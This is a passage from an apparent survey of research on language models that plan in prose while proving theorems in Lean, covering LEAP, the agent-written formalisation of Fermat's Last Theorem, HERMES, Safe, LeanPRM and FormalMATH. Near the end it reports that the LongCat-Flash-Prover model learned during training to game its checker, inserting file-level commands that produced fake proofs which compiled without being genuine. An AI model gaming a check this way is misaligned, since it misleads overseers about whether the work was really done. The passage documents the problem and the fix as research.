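| 671 billion parameters | yes | 61.9% | 82.4% | 88.9% | 49 |
| 671 billion parameters | no | 59.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% | 16 |
| 7 billion parameters | yes | 58.6% | 75.6% | 82.0% | 11 |
| 7 billion parameters | no | 55.5% | 68.0% | 75.0% | 23 |

As with Lean-STaR, planning made little difference on the first attempt and much more over many attempts. Comparing equal numbers of attempts gives planning an unfair advantage, because the large model's answers averaged 6,752 tokens with a plan and 762 without. But planning still did better with far fewer tokens, solving 82.4% of problems in 32 attempts (about 216,000 tokens per problem), compared with 78.3% in 8,192 attempts without a plan (about 6.2 million tokens per problem).

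This is the strongest evidence so far that planning in words helps a prover, but the two modes had different training. The large model learned to write bare proofs from successful earlier proofs, while its planning mode was also trained on the joined examples and with reinforcement learning. Some of the gap may come from this extra training.

On PutnamBench, by contrast, the small model solved 23 problems without a plan and 11 with one. Ren and colleagues traced part of this difference to a single technique. The large model had failed to solve 13 of the problems that the small model solved without a plan, and the small model's proofs often used the same two Mathlib tools for the sizes of finite sets. That looks more like a trick learned in training than a general advantage of not planning, though the plan also did not help the small model find the trick.

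### How LEAP plans

Mathematicians who formalise long proofs often work from a blueprint, a roadmap in ordinary mathematical prose that links each statement to its Lean version and includes a graph of which statements depend on which. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem uses one. LEAP, a system that Kung and colleagues published in June 2026, has a language model write small blueprints as it works. It uses only general-purpose models, mainly Gemini 3.1 Pro, with none trained specially for Lean.

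LEAP tries the direct path first. The model writes an informal proof of the current goal and translates it into Lean. It then revises the code in response to compiler errors, and can look up theorems with the Mathlib search engine LeanSearch. If the direct path fails, LEAP takes the decomposition path. It turns a blueprint into a Lean sketch and applies the same two paths to each lemma.

In an example from Kung and colleagues, the task is to prove that, for any integers c₀, c₁, c₂, … with c₀ not zero, there is some k for which the polynomial c₀ + c₁x + … + cₖxᵏ has fewer than k distinct real roots. LEAP's sketch sets K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂, picks a k that is at least 2 and greater than K, and leaves four lemmas unproved. The hard lemma is that a polynomial of degree k with k distinct real roots must have k ≤ K.

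The blueprint for that lemma explains the idea in prose. For each root, the product of cₖ and all the other roots is a number, and the standard formulas linking coefficients to roots show that the squares of these k numbers add up to K. The product of the k numbers is, apart from its sign, cₖ times a power of c₀. That is a non-zero integer, so the product of the squares is at least 1. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the average square is then at least 1, so K is at least k. For x² − 3x + 2, whose roots are 1 and 2, the two numbers are 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 5, which is (−3)² − 2·2·1.

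After the prose, the blueprint lists seven smaller lemmas in Lean, explains the purpose of each in a sentence, and outlines how to assemble them. Choosing which numbers to square takes insight, and Lean's automation probably would not have found that step. The identities that follow are tedious but ordinary, and LEAP can prove them one by one.

LEAP keeps its goals and splits in a graph. A goal can have several alternative splits, and proving every lemma in one of them is enough. Branches that need the same lemma share a single entry, so the lemma only has to be proved once. A blueprint can also add lemmas that the current split doesn't need but later goals might use. Before adding a split, LEAP checks that it wouldn't make any lemma depend on itself.

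Lean can confirm that the lemmas imply the goal, but not that they are easier to prove. LEAP therefore uses a language model to review whether the lemmas in each split are relevant, simpler than the goal and likely to lead to a proof. If the review is poor, LEAP tries another split. Without this review, the system once unfolded the definitions in a goal to make a lemma, then folded them back up to make the next lemma, which was identical to the original goal. Every step compiled, and the system repeated this cycle until its budget ran out.

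### What LEAP's results show about the plan

LEAP proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition in at most two runs each. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved none of them in 128 single-shot attempts, and Harmonic's Aristotle proved nine. Numina-Lean-Agent and Axiom's prover are also reported to have proved all 12. The reported total running times were 822 minutes for LEAP, 2,682 for Axiom's prover and 3,889 for Numina-Lean-Agent, though different models and hardware may explain some of the gap.

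The 60 olympiad-style problems, which Kung and colleagues formalised as Lean-IMO-Bench, separate the systems better:

| System | Easier 30 problems | Harder 30 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single-shot, 128 attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Hilbert, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a specialised Lean prover | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Aristotle | 76.7% | 20.0% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
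| Numina-Lean-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 with Gemini | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem in both halves. It solved only two of the eight harder combinatorics problems and two of the fourteen geometry problems. Geometry is hard to express in Lean with Mathlib alone.

LEAP's ablations concern the components around the plan. LEAP solved eight fewer problems out of 60 when it stored lemmas in a simple tree, whose branches could not share them. Without the reviewer, it failed to solve Putnam problem A5 in eight runs, while the full system had needed two, but Kung and colleagues tried this on only that problem. They also tested the direct path alone on the easier problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36.6% with one attempt and up to 20 rounds of corrections based on compiler feedback, against 20.0%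 with 128 independent attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained specially for Lean, got slightly worse with the same feedback.

Kung and colleagues argue that prose makes the work "less brittle" than writing Lean directly, which is plausible, but they report no score for LEAP with either the informal proof or the blueprint removed. The comparison with Hilbert doesn't isolate the effect of prose either, because Hilbert also plans in prose with Gemini.

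Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a correct prose proof of each problem and asked it to write the Lean proof in one go. The share of problems it solved in 128 attempts did not change, though its average success rate per attempt on the harder problems rose from 0.2% to 0.8%. The prose proof was of almost no use to a model that could not write a long Lean proof in one piece. That fits the case for formalising in pieces, but it leaves open how much of LEAP's success depends on writing the blueprint in prose first.

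LEAP has also worked on research mathematics. It formalised part of a solution to a problem of Donald Knuth's about splitting a network into three closed loops, turning about 20 pages of dense informal argument into more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Other mathematicians had written the argument, so LEAP had a plan to follow. It also proved nine problems posed by Paul Erdős, this time from their Lean statements alone. Another system, AlphaProof Nexus, had already solved all nine.

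### Fermat's Last Theorem in pieces

The largest examples of the approach are two formalisations of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that its Claude agents had written in 11 days.

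The agents worked through Prove2Me, a platform for shared formalisation. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind it, describes the central idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each theorem has a card with a prose description and a Lean statement that ends in `sorry`. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prove2Me* that a proof may import a theorem nobody has proved yet. Such a proof is a sketch, and the parent theorem counts as proved once all its imports are. They add that having many agents fill in `sorry`s in shared files scales badly, because agents get in each other's way and each change forces Lean to recompile everything that depends on it.

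Their running example is a theorem about cubes. Choose more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. The sketch rests on three main lemmas:

- A certain matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s, which records which corners are neighbours, has the eigenvalue √n for half of its dimensions and −√n for the rest.
- Deleting rows and the matching columns limits how far the eigenvalues can move, so when more than half the corners remain, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
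- The largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest number of neighbours.

An agent can prove any of these lemmas without loading the others. During this project, one agent built a sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, the tree grew to 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. Dozens of agents wrote about 6 billion tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people occasionally suggested priorities and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and confirmed that it checks. On a 96-core machine,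 compiling it took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

In this run, agents searched the prose descriptions on the cards for results they could reuse, which Anthropic says led to a simpler proof. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, agents usually checked in words that it was true, and this caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent found an error in another's reasoning about power series, and the second agent gave up its planned route. On the fifth, an agent stuck on one approach to a geometry problem switched to a purely algebraic one. Both examples come from excerpts selected mostly by Claude, and Anthropic has not checked the mathematics in them. The agents estimated time poorly in their written plans. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks to finish proving a major theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished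 that evening.

The agents took their overall strategy from a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, and Buzzard thinks the formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The run therefore shows that agents can divide a known proof into thousands of pieces and formalise them, but not whether they could devise a plan of that size.

Before moving to Prove2Me, the agents failed several times because they lost track of the state of the project. This suggests that a shared record of what remains to prove is important, but the move also changed how the agents compiled and searched, and nobody tested these changes separately. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own smaller projects, which adopted newer models and the new platform at the same time. In one of these, six agents running on two consumer subscriptions formalised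 a textbook, while an earlier project of similar size had used 30,000 agents.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how Anthropic repeated the feat in November 2026 without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions. This time the team had 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. They received 60 Lean statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 milestones, each with a one-line prose description. They also had a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. They shared their work through a code repository and an ordinary database, where they claimed tasks and left notes.

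The team finished in 28.7 hours. It used about 2 billion tokens, a third as many as the first run, and its proof was a little under 2 million lines, one-seventh as long as the first. The improvement can't be credited to the short plan, because the model was newer, the team was much larger and the 47 lemmas came ready-made. The milestones were also a substantial plan, since they gave the agents intermediate results to aim for.

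Neither run included a comparison without the plan. No team tried to prove the theorem without the route or the milestones, and none worked from the Lean statements alone, without the prose descriptions.

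## The case for checking informal reasoning in Lean as it proceeds

In the systems described so far, the prose helps the model find a Lean proof, which is the final product. A model can also solve a problem in ordinary language and call Lean along the way to check particular claims. It then produces a written solution with an answer, but no formal proof of the whole.

The case for checking each step as it is written is that an early error can carry into later steps. One problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions with short answers, asks for every x that satisfies sin(arctan x + arccot(1/x)) = 1/3. Suppose a model starts by replacing arccot(1/x) with arctan x. The equation becomes sin(2 arctan x) = 1/3, which simplifies to x² − 6x + 1 = 0, and the solutions are 3 + 2√2 and 3 − 2√2. The algebra is right, but under the common convention that arccot takes values between 0 and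 π, the replacement is valid only when x is positive. For negative x, arccot(1/x) equals π + arctan x, which gives two more solutions, −3 + 2√2 and −3 − 2√2. Nothing later in the working contradicts the mistake, so the model is unlikely to recheck it.

Developers usually guard against such slips with a second model that scores the work. An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, and a process reward model scores each step. Training a process reward model takes many labelled steps, and people labelled about 800,000 by hand for one training set, PRM800K. Math-Shepherd, a process reward model, avoids the hand labelling by having a model continue from a given step several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score predicts whether the solution will succeed but doesn't establish that the step is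 true. A false step can score well if models often recover from it.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement is true, and the result does not vary from one run to the next. But the kernel can check a prose claim only after another language model translates it into Lean. Checking prose in Lean therefore replaces a fallible judgement about whether a step is right with a fallible judgement about whether the Lean statement means the same as the step. This helps only if the second judgement is more reliable.

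### Checking finished solutions

The earliest version of the idea checks solutions only after they are complete. In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to translate informal mathematics into Isabelle, checked the result automatically for consistency and rejected the solutions that failed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, this method beat majority voting, which picks the most common answer among many samples, by more than 12%.

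Liu and colleagues check single steps instead of whole solutions. In their method, Safe, a model writes five solutions to a problem, and GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would justify each step. If a step transforms an inequality, for example, the old inequality becomes the hypothesis and the new one the goal. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 then makes up to 16 attempts to prove each theorem. Every step ends in one of four states: it needed no check, the translation failed, Lean accepted a proof, or the prover found none. A tiny neural network takes only the sequence of states as input and outputs a score. Safe combines this with the score from a process reward model and picks the solution with the highest combined score.

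In tests by Liu and colleagues, the open 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 answered 49.1% of MATH-500 correctly with one solution per problem. Picking the best of five solutions with the process reward model alone raised this to 58.1%, and Safe raised it to 60.0%. Most of the gain came from having five solutions to choose from, and Lean added about ten correct answers out of 500. Combining the process reward model with an outcome reward model, without Lean, reached 59.6%, two problems short of Safe. Safe's advantage over that combination was larger with DeepSeek-Math, a weaker solver, which scored 52.4% with Safe and 50.1% with the combination.

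Whether the prover could prove a single step was weak evidence of whether the whole solution reached the right answer. Of the steps it proved, 56.7% came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps whose proof failed. Some of those failures probably came from a bad translation or a weak prover rather than a false step.

Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, check only the final answers. A solver lists eight candidate answers in order of confidence, and each becomes a Lean theorem stating that the answer is correct. Earlier methods called the translation model once per candidate, but Feng and Shi translate one candidate and edit the answer in place for the other seven, which takes about 1.5 calls per problem. Their method selected answers more accurately than separate translation did in all 12 combinations of solver and benchmark. The largest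 gain was for Gemini 3 Pro on the 2024 AIME, from 12 to 19 correct out of 30.

This method checks only that the theorem compiles. For the x + 1/x problem, a theorem giving the least value as 3 compiles as readily as one giving 2. The method returns the highest-ranked candidate that compiles, which will usually be the solver's first choice. The main comparison does not include a score for always taking the first choice. Separate translation may have done worse mainly because more of its translations of right answers failed to compile. Feng and Shi also tried requiring a proof, with one attempt per candidate. Accuracy then fell to between 4% and 31%, and about 7% of the wrong answers received complete proofs because the translation had turned them into true statements.

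Choosing among finished solutions also doesn't help when all of them are wrong. At least one of Llama 3.1's five solutions was right on 70.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so no selection method could have scored higher. To do better, a system has to check the reasoning while the model can still change it.

### One claim's path through HERMES

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the solver a tool that it can call while reasoning. The instructions ask the solver to check every critical step, submitting one step at a time in English with the assumptions that step relies on. The solver decides which steps are critical. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general-purpose model, called the tool 5.5 times per problem on MATH-500 and 10.4 times on AIME.

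The trigonometry problem above is one of their examples. Here the claim to check is that arccot(1/x) = arctan x when x is negative. HERMES first searches its memory, a database of claims from the same solution that Lean has already confirmed, and retrieves the three most similar. It passes them with the new claim to a translation model with 8 billion parameters, which writes a Lean statement ending in `sorry`. The statement could look like this:

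```lean
theorem step (x y : ℝ) (hx : x < 0)
    (hy : 0 < y ∧ y < Real.pi)
    (hcot : Real.cos y / Real.sin y = 1 / x) :
    y = Real.arctan x := by
  sorry
```

Here y is arccot(1/x), the number between 0 and π whose cotangent is 1/x. If Lean compiles the statement, the solver compares a back-translation with the original claim. If the statement doesn't compile or the back-translation doesn't match, HERMES gets a new translation, up to four times in all.

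A second 8-billion-parameter model, trained to write Lean proofs, then tries to prove the statement and, in parallel, its negation, with four attempts at each. Here the negation is easy to prove because y is positive by `hy`, while the arctangent of a negative number is negative, so the two can't be equal.

HERMES returns one of three verdicts: correct, incorrect, or verification failure, which means that it found no acceptable translation or could prove neither the claim nor its negation. It distinguishes the last two verdicts by trying to prove the negation. Safe has no such step, so it cannot distinguish a false claim from a hard one. HERMES marks the arccot claim "incorrect". In the printed solution, the model reviews the range of arccot, derives π + arctan x for negative x, and finds all four solutions.

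When Lean confirms a claim, HERMES adds the prose version to its memory. Later translations can include it as a hypothesis, so the prover doesn't have to prove it again. This keeps the steps of a long solution connected, but it can also carry a mistake forward. If the prover proves a mistranslated version of a claim, the original claim enters the memory as though Lean had confirmed it.

The verdict in the example also depends on the range of arccot written into `hy`. Some textbooks define arccot to have values between −π/2 and π/2. With that definition, the model's first identity also holds for negative x, and the equation has only two solutions. Lean cannot determine which convention the question uses.

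### How much HERMES added

OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini solved 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems with a plain chain of thought and 26 with HERMES. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 15 to 21. These headline results come from single runs. Ospanov and colleagues also report averages over five runs, shown below as problems solved out of 30. The third row is a version of Safe that uses the same newer Lean models as HERMES. Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters.

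| Method | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 21.4 | 14.8 | 5.6 |
| Best of five, outcome reward model (Skywork) | 21.6 | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Best of five, updated Safe | 24.2 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| HERMES, one solution | 25.2 | 22.4 | 8.4 |

The 19 came from an unlucky run of o3-mini, and the average gain is about four problems, not seven. Updated Safe comes within one problem of HERMES on this model. The gain for DeepSeek-V3.2 is slightly larger than the headline figure and several times the spread between runs, which was between one and two problems. However, the repeated runs all used the same 30 problems from a single competition, which is a small sample and does not show how HERMES would do on other problems.

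On the larger and easier MATH-500, DeepSeek-V3.2 started at 96.6% and gained about eight problems out of 500 on average. On HARDMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems that students wrote for a graduate class, its score rose from 25.6% to 33.6% in a single run.

Each problem had a limit of 15 minutes and 8,192 tokens, including the prompt. That is short for a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also ran with its thinking mode off. A plain chain of thought has to fit any checking within the token limit, while HERMES gives part of that work to two other models. With higher limits, the plain model might have caught some of its own errors, and the experiments do not measure how much HERMES would then add.

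The reward-model baselines chose among five solutions. Ospanov and colleagues also raised the number to 60 and kept HERMES at one. None of the reward-based methods caught up with HERMES on DeepSeek-V3.1, the predecessor of V3.2, but two did on Qwen3-8B. Given 20 or more samples, updated Safe and ArmoRM, an outcome reward model, both passed 92% on MATH-500, compared with 91.2% for HERMES, but they used about 28 times as many tokens. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that selection works better on small models because the quality of their solutions varies more. The table shows Skywork slightly ahead of HERMES on Qwen3-8B even with five samples.

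HERMES used one-sixth to one-fourth as many reasoning tokens as best-of-five selection. Ospanov and colleagues estimated that its total computation, including the translator and the prover, was close to that of a single chain of thought.

### What the gain depends on

In ablations with DeepSeek-V3.1, HERMES solved fewer of the 30 AIME problems without either its memory or its proving model. It solved 20 with both, 18 without the memory, and 15 without the proving model, when it had only Lean's built-in solvers to settle each claim. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 14.4 with a plain chain of thought. On MATH-500, HERMES without the proving model scored 93.0%, below the plain model's 95.6%.

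In the second ablation, the model still had to state each claim precisely, with its assumptions, and HERMES still translated it. Almost none of the gain remained, which suggests that it came mainly from the verdicts rather than from writing claims out carefully.

Bad translations into Lean can make a model do worse with the tool than without it. On HARDMath2, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved about 23% of the problems with no tool. With HERMES it solved 30.3% when the translator had four attempts per claim, but only 16.6% when it had one. Ospanov and colleagues don't explain why that score was lower than the plain model's. Repeated failures may use up the limited tokens and make the model doubt correct steps.

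The HERMES experiments do not separately test whether the Lean kernel's verdicts are more reliable than a model's scores. HERMES differs from the reward-model baselines both because its verdicts come from Lean and because they arrive during the reasoning. No baseline used a language model to answer the same tool calls with its own judgement of each step, which would have been a fairer comparison.

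Ospanov and colleagues had human experts read 100 of the translated steps, half of which HERMES had proved. The experts judged 86% of the translations faithful on MATH-500 and 80% on AIME. With about ten calls per AIME problem, that is roughly two mistranslated claims per problem, though not all of them would change the verdict. Liu and colleagues got a similar 80.9% for Safe, but used a language model as the judge. *FaithformBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this kind of translation. A later section covers how far a compiled check supports the prose beside it.

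The prover settled 87% of the translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. It was weakest in geometry. In samples of 50 steps from each benchmark that HERMES could neither prove nor refute, 16 were geometry on MATH-500 and 14 on AIME, compared with 1 and 6 in equal samples of successes. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to the uneven coverage of Mathlib, which has about 5,800 declarations in geometry and 7,500 in combinatorics but more than 56,000 in algebra.

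The evidence on combinatorics is less clear. None of the successful steps sampled from MATH-500 were combinatorial, but nine of those from AIME were. In Liu and colleagues' collection of 30,809 translated steps, the prover proved 81.4% of the combinatorics steps, about the same as in algebra. It proved 72.3% of the geometry steps. Statements in combinatorics and geometry were longer than in other areas, so they may be harder to translate as well as to prove.

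### Borrowing a Lean prover without its verdicts

Training on Lean might also help a model with prose problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Reason Formally*, tested this with a distilled 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover. They first turn the question into a claim that an answer exists, so "Find the smallest positive C for which this inequality holds" becomes "prove that there is a smallest positive C for which it holds". An existing translation model puts the claim into Lean, and the prover receives both the original question and the Lean theorem. In its long chain of thought, the prover tends to answer the question in prose before it starts the Lean proof. A general-purpose model extracts the answer from that text.

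A problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts gave the right answer. On MATH-500, the method solved 89.8% of problems, compared with 85.2% for Qwen3-8B reasoning in prose, a gain of 23 problems. On 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, a series of school contests, it solved 84.3%, compared with 79.5%, a gain of four.

Most of the gain on MATH-500 doesn't require the Lean-trained model, since the method still reached 88.3% when Wang, Li and colleagues replaced the prover with Qwen3-8B. The prover also answers the prose question first even if the Lean theorem beside it is about an unrelated problem, so the theorem probably has little influence on the answer. A limit of 8,192 tokens per query may have hurt the baseline, which solved none of the 23 extra problems even with 64 attempts and typically got stuck in loops of self-reflection without giving a valid answer. The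 method doesn't use the result of Lean's check to choose the answer, which Wang, Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Lean's verdicts as training labels

HERMES runs Lean on every new problem. Another option is to use Lean only during training, to teach a model which prose steps are sound. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses Lean in training to check whole answers rather than individual steps. It translates a question and a proposed answer into Lean, checks that the translation is consistent with the original, and uses a successful proof as a training signal.

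Getting a usable signal for each step is harder. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a failed attempt on logic problems. The model had to write its reasoning in prose and then a complete Lean proof, and its reward depended on Lean's result. It earned that reward only 13.8% of the time on one test set and 4.4% on another. The proofs that compiled were typically a single general-purpose tactic, such as Lean's simplifier `simp`, and had little to do with the steps in the prose. The model's answers were less accurate and its reasoning less sound than those of a model trained only on whether its final answers were right.

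*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having stronger models write the data in advance. Claude Sonnet 5, or Claude Opus 4.8 in an earlier batch, writes a proof in numbered steps, each pairing a sentence of prose with the Lean that carries it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then repair the mistakes that the training needs. Lean then compiles the proof. Every step before the first failure is labelled correct, and the failing step and all later steps are labelled incorrect. If a step fails, a second model call decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean, and tries once to repair errors that are only in the Lean. The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, none of them annotated by humans.

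In audits by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a pass from Lean was much more reliable than a failure. They had Claude Opus 5 look for the first error in 100 proofs without showing it Lean's labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs that Lean had marked correct, and found no error in 20 of the 47 marked incorrect for which it gave a usable answer. Many of those 20 turned out to be failures of the formalisation, so the team dropped every proof whose first error was of that type. Some wrong labels remain, as Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of every 30 flagged steps to be sound in the two largest classes of mathematical error.

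The team then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to label prose steps as correct or incorrect without seeing any Lean. On 200 held-out proofs, training raised the share it labelled correctly at every step from 48.2% to 74.7%. Training the same model on PRM800K's human labels raised this to 60.3%. The held-out proofs came from the same process as the Lean-labelled training data, which favours the model trained on Lean labels, but that model also did better on three of the four outside benchmarks. On the fourth, ProcessBench, it scored 74.9 and the model trained on human labels scored 83.0. ProcessBench's short solutions resemble those in PRM800K, and its labelling is more lenient about missing justifications.

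The practical benefit so far is small. When the verifier chose one of 16 attempted proofs of an olympiad problem, its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the verifier trained on human labels. Large commercial models judge such proofs better without special training. On the same collection of human-graded olympiad proofs, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4% and the small verifier scored 66.4%, while random guessing would score 50%.

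Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same proofs labelled by a language model instead of Lean, so some of the improvement over PRM800K may come from training on full proofs rather than from Lean's labels. PRM800K consists of short solutions to problems with a final answer.

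## The case that compiler feedback and training matter more than the words

Provers that reason in prose usually beat provers that don't, but the prose is rarely the only difference. The provers that use it also write far more text per problem, many have had extra training, and the newest read Lean's error messages as they work. Any of these could raise the score even without the prose. Lean-STaR controlled for one of them, the extra training, by giving the version without thoughts its own round of expert iteration. The version with thoughts still solved eight more of the 244 problems.

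A sceptic can also argue that prose is the wrong kind of help. A sentence such as "consider the equation modulo 13" leaves out the list of cases, the names of the Mathlib theorems and the exact form in which a tactic needs each fact. The prover still has to find all of these, and a mistake in any of them makes the proof fail.

Knowing the mathematics and proving it in Lean seem to be fairly separate skills. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave models undergraduate and graduate problems from the *MathAdv* benchmark and asked them to pick the most useful theorem or strategy for each from a list. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked correctly 82.9% of the time. Goedel-Prover-SFT, an open model trained to write Lean, picked correctly 21.2% of the time, about what guessing among five options would give. Yet each model proved 10.6% of the theorems in Lean.

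### A supplied solution against the model's own reasoning

In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much prose helps on 425 Lean problems, mostly at high-school level. They used two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, one trained only on example proofs and one also trained with reinforcement learning. These were the only provers in the study trained on all three prompt styles being compared. The first style asks for Lean code alone, and the second asks the model to write its own reasoning between the Lean steps. The third does the same as the second but also supplies a complete prose solution. Each model made 3,200 attempts per problem.

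| Prompt | Trained on examples only | Also reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lean code alone | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Own reasoning plus a supplied solution | 49.2% | 51.2% |
| Own reasoning | 50.6% | 51.7% |

Both models did best with their own reasoning, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the supplied solutions added noise. The differences are small, since adding a solution lowered the first model's total by about six problems and the second's by about two. The paper also reports two scores for the second model's Lean code alone at 3,200 attempts, 49.8% here and 50.35% elsewhere, and that discrepancy is as large as the two-problem gap. Both models still did better with supplied solutions than with Lean code alone.

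Yu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model. It rose from an average of 1.93 with the model's own reasoning to 5.07 with a supplied solution. They interpreted the rise as uncertainty caused by the prose. But someone else's writing is usually less predictable to a model than its own, so the rise doesn't show that the solutions misled it.

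Their main example is a proof that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. On its own, the model considered remainders on division by 13. A cube can only leave a remainder of 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and a fourth power can only leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. Adding one from each list gives every remainder except 7. The model stated the cases as Lean hypotheses, and `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic, ruled out each combination.

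The supplied solution used remainders on division by 7 instead. The model followed it, and the proof failed. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between informal reasoning and Lean's tactics. They think the solution was right in outline but omitted the parameters and case distinctions that the tactics need, so `omega` lacked the facts to reach a contradiction.

The supplied solution is wrong. It claims that a fourth power leaves 0, 1 or 2 on division by 7, but 3⁴ = 81 leaves 4. It also claims that no combination of remainders adds up to 7, but 7 leaves remainder 0, so the equation holds modulo 7 whenever x and y are both multiples of 7. `omega` therefore had no contradiction to find, and more detail would not have helped. The example shows only that a false plan doesn't lead to a proof.

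The LEAP experiments are better evidence for a mismatch, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved no more problems in one pass with correct prose proofs than without them.

### When prose from outside helps

Even taken at face value, FormalMATH is evidence against giving a model someone else's prose, not against having it reason before writing Lean. When the models wrote their own reasoning, the first solved about 15 more problems than with Lean code alone, and the second solved about 8 more. These gains are also modest, and the experiment did not account for the extra text the models generated.

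Whether outside prose helps depends on the model that receives it. Yuan and colleagues turned their multiple-choice questions into hints that named the right theorem or strategy. The hints raised the scores of two general-purpose DeepSeek models and substantially lowered those of two versions of Goedel-Prover. A model trained almost entirely on Lean may gain little from a sentence of advice, and the advice makes the prompt look less like its training data.

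*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from outside prose. The system writes a blueprint of lemmas in Lean, tries to prove each lemma, and revises the blueprint around the failures. It had failed on nine competition problems in 4 to 12 runs each. When given a prose proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro to base its first blueprint on, it solved all nine, with one to four successes per problem over a similar number of runs.

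The runs without Gemini's proof also contained prose, because the blueprint prompt requires a statement and a proof sketch in words for every lemma. So the experiment compares plans by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open model that runs the system, with plans by Gemini, which is stronger at mathematics. This is good evidence that a better plan helps, but it doesn't measure how much planning in words helps. The headline result on PutnamBench, a rise from 75.6% to 88.8% with prose guidance, is weaker evidence because it compares one run per problem with four.

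### Learning to use Lean's errors

A tool-integrated prover can call Lean while it works. It writes a proof, reads the errors, reasons again and revises, until the proof compiles or the budget runs out. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward only if the final proof passes the check. That reward also reinforces the prose between the attempts, although nothing scores it directly.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes how the Chinese company Meituan trained a model with 560 billion parameters this way. If all the model's separate attempts at a theorem fail, the training program picks the one with the fewest errors, returns Lean's messages and lets the model revise it. Only sequences that end in a valid proof become training examples of successful revision, and reinforcement learning follows.

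Around the 80th step of reinforcement learning, the pass rate on training problems rose sharply because the model had learned to cheat. The check confirmed only that the file compiled and that the target theorem was unchanged, so the model added commands and definitions elsewhere in the file that produced fake proofs. On 1,024 training problems, 1,003 of its proofs compiled, but only 286 were genuine. The team added a program that parses the Lean code and looks for such tricks, then resumed training from step 80. Afterward, 715 of the model's proofs compiled, and 499 were genuine.

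Meituan's team then tested the finished model with and without Lean, allowing about 32 attempts per problem. Each call to Lean counted towards the limit.

| Method | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, no Lean feedback | 84.4% | 19.9% | 4.9% |
| Whole proof with Lean feedback | 90.2% | 36.1% | 10.4% |
| Proof sketch first, with Lean feedback | 93.9% | 47.3% | 28.9% |

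Feedback doubled the score on PutnamBench, the hardest benchmark, and sketching then nearly tripled it, so error messages were not the largest factor there. The sketches are Lean code, so the second gain comes from splitting up the proof and is little evidence about the effect of prose. The results include no run with the model's thinking switched off.

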